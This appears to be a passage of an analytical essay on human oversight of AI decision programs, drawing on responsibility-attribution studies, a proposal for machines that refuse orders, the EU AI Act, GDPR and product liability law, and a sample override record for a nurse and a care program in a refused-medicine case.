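Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, tested how people assign responsibility as an AI system does more of the work. They asked 300 adults to judge a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information, a mistake much like leaving out the patient's confusion. The AI system searched documents, recommended a decision that the human reviewer could revise, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer checked for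 obvious errors. Across these scenarios, the reviewer's average responsibility rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI system's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76.

The reviewer's authority and chances to step in changed along with the AI system's role, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Liu and Li also could not reconstruct exactly how the survey assigned people to the three versions or why 18 of the original 318 records were missing. The result suggests that people are somewhat lenient toward a reviewer with little to do, but with a score of 3.87, respondents were far from excusing that reviewer.

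### Where people and the formulas differ

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the 1/(k + 1) score roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The score doesn't explain how people judged the doctors in the four cancer stories. The outcome depended on the doctor's choice in each, so the doctor would always score 1, yet people thought some of the choices much more reasonable than others. Liu and Li's participants also seem to have treated responsibility partly as something to divide, giving the reviewer less when they gave the AI system more. But on Chockler and Halpern's measure, a reviewer who could have rejected the recommendation scores 1 however much of the analysis the machine did.

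Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure does better if we assume that people treat usual practice and the AI system's advice as two pieces of evidence. If both count equally, a doctor who gives the standard dose on the AI system's advice follows both, so the alternative looked worse and the doctor's blame is 0. When the two conflict, neither dose looked safer, so blame is again 0. Only a doctor who rejects standard advice goes against both and gets a positive blame score. The German doctors' ratings fit this fairly well, with three averages between 5.79 and 6.07 and only the rejection of standard advice clearly lower at 5.31. The American adults also rated the two cases where practice and advice conflict below accepting standard advice, which the measure does not predict.

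People's greater leniency toward a radiologist who read the scan twice also fits the formula. A radiologist who read it only once, with the AI system's result already in view, could easily have done a second reading that might have caught the bleed, while one who read it twice had already taken that step. But the researchers didn't test why people were more lenient, and participants may simply have taken two readings as a sign of conscientiousness.

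Douer and Meyer's measure only partly matches how participants in the drone experiment rated their own responsibility. If people chose at random among the selectable actions, and each of the six came up equally often overall, the measure would put their responsibility at 0 with one action, 0.39 with two, 0.77 with four and 1 with six. Participants' ratings were also lower with one action, but they did not rise significantly beyond two. People apparently care more about whether they had a choice than about how much their choices varied.

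The final crash also shows that beliefs matter. It would have happened whichever action a participant picked, so a formula that used the true probabilities would assign everyone zero blame. Participants who had several options still felt responsible, perhaps because they thought another option would have worked. This result is closer to measures of blame based on what a person believed, although some participants may have been thinking of earlier crashes.

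None of these studies tested an override of moral advice. Forcing medicine on a patient when the program recommended respecting the refusal is probably similar to rejecting standard advice, which people judged most harshly. If the program recommended forcing the medicine and the nurse refused, the closest match is rejecting an unusual dose, which people rated about the same as accepting it, or slightly lower. Nobody has tested whether a jury would see that respecting a lucid refusal can't turn out to be wrong in the way a dose can.

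## Rules for permitting and recording an override

Jurors judge an override after someone has been harmed, but a hospital has to decide beforehand who may override a program, on what grounds, and what they must record.

### When a person may force a machine to obey

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes such grounds for the reverse of the refused-medicine case, in which a person gives an order and a machine refuses it. For example, a nurse might tell the care robot to give the medicine, and the robot might refuse because the patient has refused it. Unlike a program that only advises, a robot that refuses can stop someone, so a person has to decide when its refusal is final.

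The table gives their answers, with examples from the same paper.

| Why the machine refuses | May the user force it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No | The owner wants a sandwich, but the robot's battery is empty |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A surgeon wants a riskier operation than a medical robot will accept |
| Danger to the surroundings | No | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers |
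| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | A passenger orders a robot taxi to drive off-road |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A user wants phishing emails sent, or a passenger wants an illegal U-turn |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill |

To override the machine, the user must show that they have the authority to do so and must agree to accept liability. If their objection is ethical or legal, they must also argue for it in a structured dialogue with the machine.

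Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides that endanger the surroundings, partly because nearby workers can't consent to the risk. But they let the user force the machine to send phishing emails, whose recipients haven't consented either. An illegal U-turn can also injure another driver. They rank forcing the machine to send the emails as more acceptable than forcing it to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital, which seems backwards.

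The surgeon example has a similar problem. They discuss it as a danger to the user, but the person at risk is the patient, and the surgeon's willingness to take responsibility can't replace the patient's consent. They also say that the blind owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to order it into the path of a car, even though the owner is the user. Perhaps this is because the owner doesn't know the car is coming, and nobody can accept a risk they are unaware of.

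In the refused-medicine case, the nurse may force the robot to give the medicine if someone labels the robot's objection as ethical, but not if they label it as concerning harm to another person.

A nurse's promise to pay for any harm from an override doesn't make the override permissible, just as offering to pay for a neighbour's fence doesn't entitle anyone to break it. The promise might settle who pays among the nurse, the hospital and the developer, but it can't remove the patient's claims against the hospital or the developer, because the patient didn't agree to it. Most nurses also couldn't afford the damages, and a button marked "I accept liability" would make it easy to create a moral crumple zone, in which the nurse takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

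A better rule would consider who could be harmed and whether they have agreed to the risk. Under this rule, a lucid patient who wanted the medicine despite its side effects could override the robot's refusal to give it, but a nurse could not override the robot's refusal to force it on a lucid patient. Patients who can't decide for themselves would need separate rules, which mental capacity law often already provides.

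### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that makes this possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

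In the case of the refused medicine, a screen with only an "accept" button would clearly fail. The developer would probably also have to tell nurses that the program gives a refusal the same weight even when the patient is confused, since that is an important limit.

People who are able to override a program may not do it well. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the duty to address automation bias on providers, although the context in which people work also causes it. If a hospital gives one nurse thirty patients, the workload may do more than anything on the screen to make the nurse accept recommendations without checking them.

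Article 14 requires a second person only for matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This check applies to accepting the machine's output, not to rejecting it.

The hospital would have its own duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A nurse's report that the rules ignore capacity could trigger that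 duty, but neither article requires the nurse to record a reason for an override.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them step in and whom they should contact next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which no identifiable person was effectively responsible when the Aadhaar biometric identity system led to a denial of food at a ration shop in India.

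None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles.

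The date for the refused-medicine program depends on its legal category. As a medical device that needs outside assessment, it would probably come under Annex I. Baldi and colleagues also hope to apply their method to medical triage, and Annex III includes emergency triage. Neither article would apply to a program outside both categories. Lawyers might also dispute whether the refused-medicine program is an AI system, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote but includes software that draws inferences from encoded knowledge.

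### When human involvement is only formal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Withholding an important medicine would probably count as significant. Where the exceptions for contracts or explicit consent allow such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Extra restrictions apply to the use of health data. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) notes that the GDPR doesn't set out an exact procedure for contesting a decision.

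Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to a decision when a nurse clicks "accept" without looking at the recommendation. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

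If nurses nearly always followed the program, a patient could make a similar argument about its recommendation. SCHUFA, though, was a separate company, while a hospital might run its own program. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that nurses accept recommendations without checking them, because careful nurses may agree with good advice.

### Who pays when a program is defective

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured patient will have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer doesn't disclose it.

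The directive also limits what a nurse's acceptance of liability could achieve. If a defect and a nurse's mistake together injure a patient, the mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may try to recover some of that money from the nurse or the hospital under national law.

The directive allows compensation for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property or data. A patient who was given medicine by force and recovered well might therefore have no claim under the directive, although the use of force could break other laws. If the program wrongly recommends that a nurse withhold medicine, the mistake is more likely to leave an injury that the directive covers than if it wrongly recommends giving medicine by force.

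### Green's objection to relying on overrides

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes flawed systems look safe to adopt and shifts the blame to the people who operate them.

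One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. The court could answer that the score may change sentences in other cases, but it gave judges little guidance on when that should happen.

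Green also thinks overrides are the wrong remedy when a program leaves out something essential. The agency should add the missing consideration or, if it can't, stop using the program. In the case of the refused medicine, if everyone knows that the rules ignore capacity, telling nurses to correct for it is a poor substitute for fixing the rules.

As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test how well people and the algorithm work together, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject the plan. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's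 approval to use surveillance technology.

He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. He thinks algorithms suit pure predictions better than decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. This view supports letting a program estimate the patient's risk but not rank that risk against the refusal.

Several researchers share Green's worry but still want human oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that it can work if overseers have enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. They think Article 14 reflects these conditions. But listing the conditions doesn't show that many workplaces meet them. A nurse's self-control at the end of a double shift, for example, depends largely on the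 hospital. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accepts that overseers can create an "illusion of control" and calls for clear roles and regular evaluation.

Green's evidence comes mainly from prediction tasks, in which the person often knows less than the algorithm, but a nurse at the bedside can notice what the program left out. Under his alternative, a committee can approve a system as thoughtlessly as a nurse can accept its advice, though it has more time than the nurse and can reject the whole system.

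Green's demand for evidence is hardest to meet when the advice is ethical and has no agreed right answer. He puts the burden of proof on the agency, so a hospital that could not meet it would have to do without the recommendation. That seems right for a program that ranks autonomy against welfare, but it is no reason to stop nurses from seeing the arguments for each side.

### Testing whether oversight works

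*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This takes little time or expertise, but a hospital could satisfy every item while its nurses accepted every recommendation without reading it. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice errors and override them correctly. That gives better evidence but takes more time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another ward or to the next version of the software.

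Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. They warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight.

A hospital could start with errors of fact, because people can identify them without agreeing about ethics. Suppose it gives a nurse 40 simulated cases, ten of which show another patient's risk figure. It would be a good result if the nurse challenged eight of the ten wrong figures and three of the 30 correct ones.

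The same nurse's challenges may be right less often on the ward, where errors are rarer. If only 20 of every 1,000 figures are wrong, a nurse who challenges 80% of those and 10% of the rest would catch 16 errors but also challenge 98 correct figures. That might still be worthwhile if a challenge means a quick look at the chart, but not if it means withholding urgent medicine. The nurse may also be less alert when errors are rare, so a test with many errors can overstate how well oversight works in practice.

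### Requiring reasons or a supervisor's approval

Some institutions require people to explain an override or get permission for it. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the safeguards that still need evaluation, citing the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County and a guide to juvenile detention. The hotline's staff overrode many faulty scores even though they needed approval. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many other good overrides the approval requirement discouraged.

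A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk assessment rated as low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. The law changed several things at once, so her findings don't isolate the effect of requiring a reason, but they suggest that the requirement is a weak constraint if a few stock words will satisfy it.

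Records of overrides can also reveal unequal treatment. Green reports that American judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, and he wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities. A hospital could check whether nurses override refusals more often when patients have dementia or speak little of the local language.

A supervisor's approval of an override, like a colleague's second opinion, is most useful when the supervisor talks to the patient. A supervisor who looks only at the screen knows less than the nurse, so their approval mostly spreads the blame.

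### A record for the refused medicine

The sample below uses Baldi and colleagues' ratings, weights and method. The times, notes and people are invented. The nurse chooses an option that the program doesn't offer.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Severity of illness 9 out of 10 (doctor, 08:30); mental condition 8 out of 10, with 10 the worst (robot, 11:50); strength of refusal 9 out of 10 (nurse, 11:55) |
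| Weights | Risk 7; refusal 9; no separate weights for the principles |
| Rules and semantics | Rules version 3; stable sets; each attack as strong as its weakest fact; inconsistency budget 0 |
| Result | Two stable sets, one for each action; withholding 9, giving 7 |
| Nurse's notes before seeing the advice | Pushed the cup away twice. Called me a burglar. (11:58) |
| What the screen showed | "Slightly recommended: do not give the medicine" (12:00); nurse did not open the arguments |
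| Choice | Withhold for now, request a capacity assessment, return at 14:00 |
| Reason | The program treated a confused "no" as a full refusal |
| Reviewer | Ward doctor, who examined the patient before seeing the advice: patient does not understand what the medicine is for (12:40) |
| Follow-up | Nurse reported the missing rule on capacity to the hospital and the developer (15:10) |

A log with only "accepted" and "overridden" would probably show this case as accepted, because the patient got no medicine at noon. It would then leave out both the nurse's disagreement and the fault in the rules.

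Dignum and colleagues list grounds for contesting a decision, which could help nurses fill in the reason for an override. Someone might object that a fact is wrong, that the decision conflicts with a value, or that the organisation misapplied a norm. Another ground is that the system counted one thing as another, for instance by treating adult children as dependants. The nurse is objecting on this last ground, because the program counted words spoken in confusion as a considered refusal. Dignum and colleagues wrote the list for people affected by a decision, so the patient's daughter could use the same grounds to object.

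An explanation of a recommendation is different from a justification for it. "The result was 9 against 7" explains the recommendation, but it doesn't show that hospital policy allows a confused patient to go without treatment. A nurse who overrides the recommendation should likewise record why the override was acceptable, as well as what prompted it.

Anyone with the inputs and the right version of the rules can rerun the program and check that it should have shown 9 against 7. They can also rerun the system that produced the risk figure. If that system gives 95%, as Baldi and colleagues report elsewhere for similar ratings, the program should have recommended giving the medicine. The recorded times can show that the nurse noticed the confusion before seeing the advice, if the software, not the nurse, enters them.

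The record can't prove that the written reason was the real one, that the robot rated the patient correctly, or that waiting until two o'clock was right. The hospital may also delete it too soon. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, usually up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence that a nurse had spotted the fault.

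A detailed record can also deter good overrides. A nurse may accept the machine's advice, which may leave only one line in a log, to avoid writing an explanation that a family's lawyer could read in full.

The hospital can reduce this pressure by having the software fill in everything except the observations, the choice and the reason, and by asking for the same entries when a nurse accepts the advice. It could also promise not to discipline nurses for reporting a missing rule. To test whether the form still deters people, the hospital could require written reasons on only some wards, put the same factual errors into simulated cases on wards with and without the requirement, and compare how many the nurses catch.
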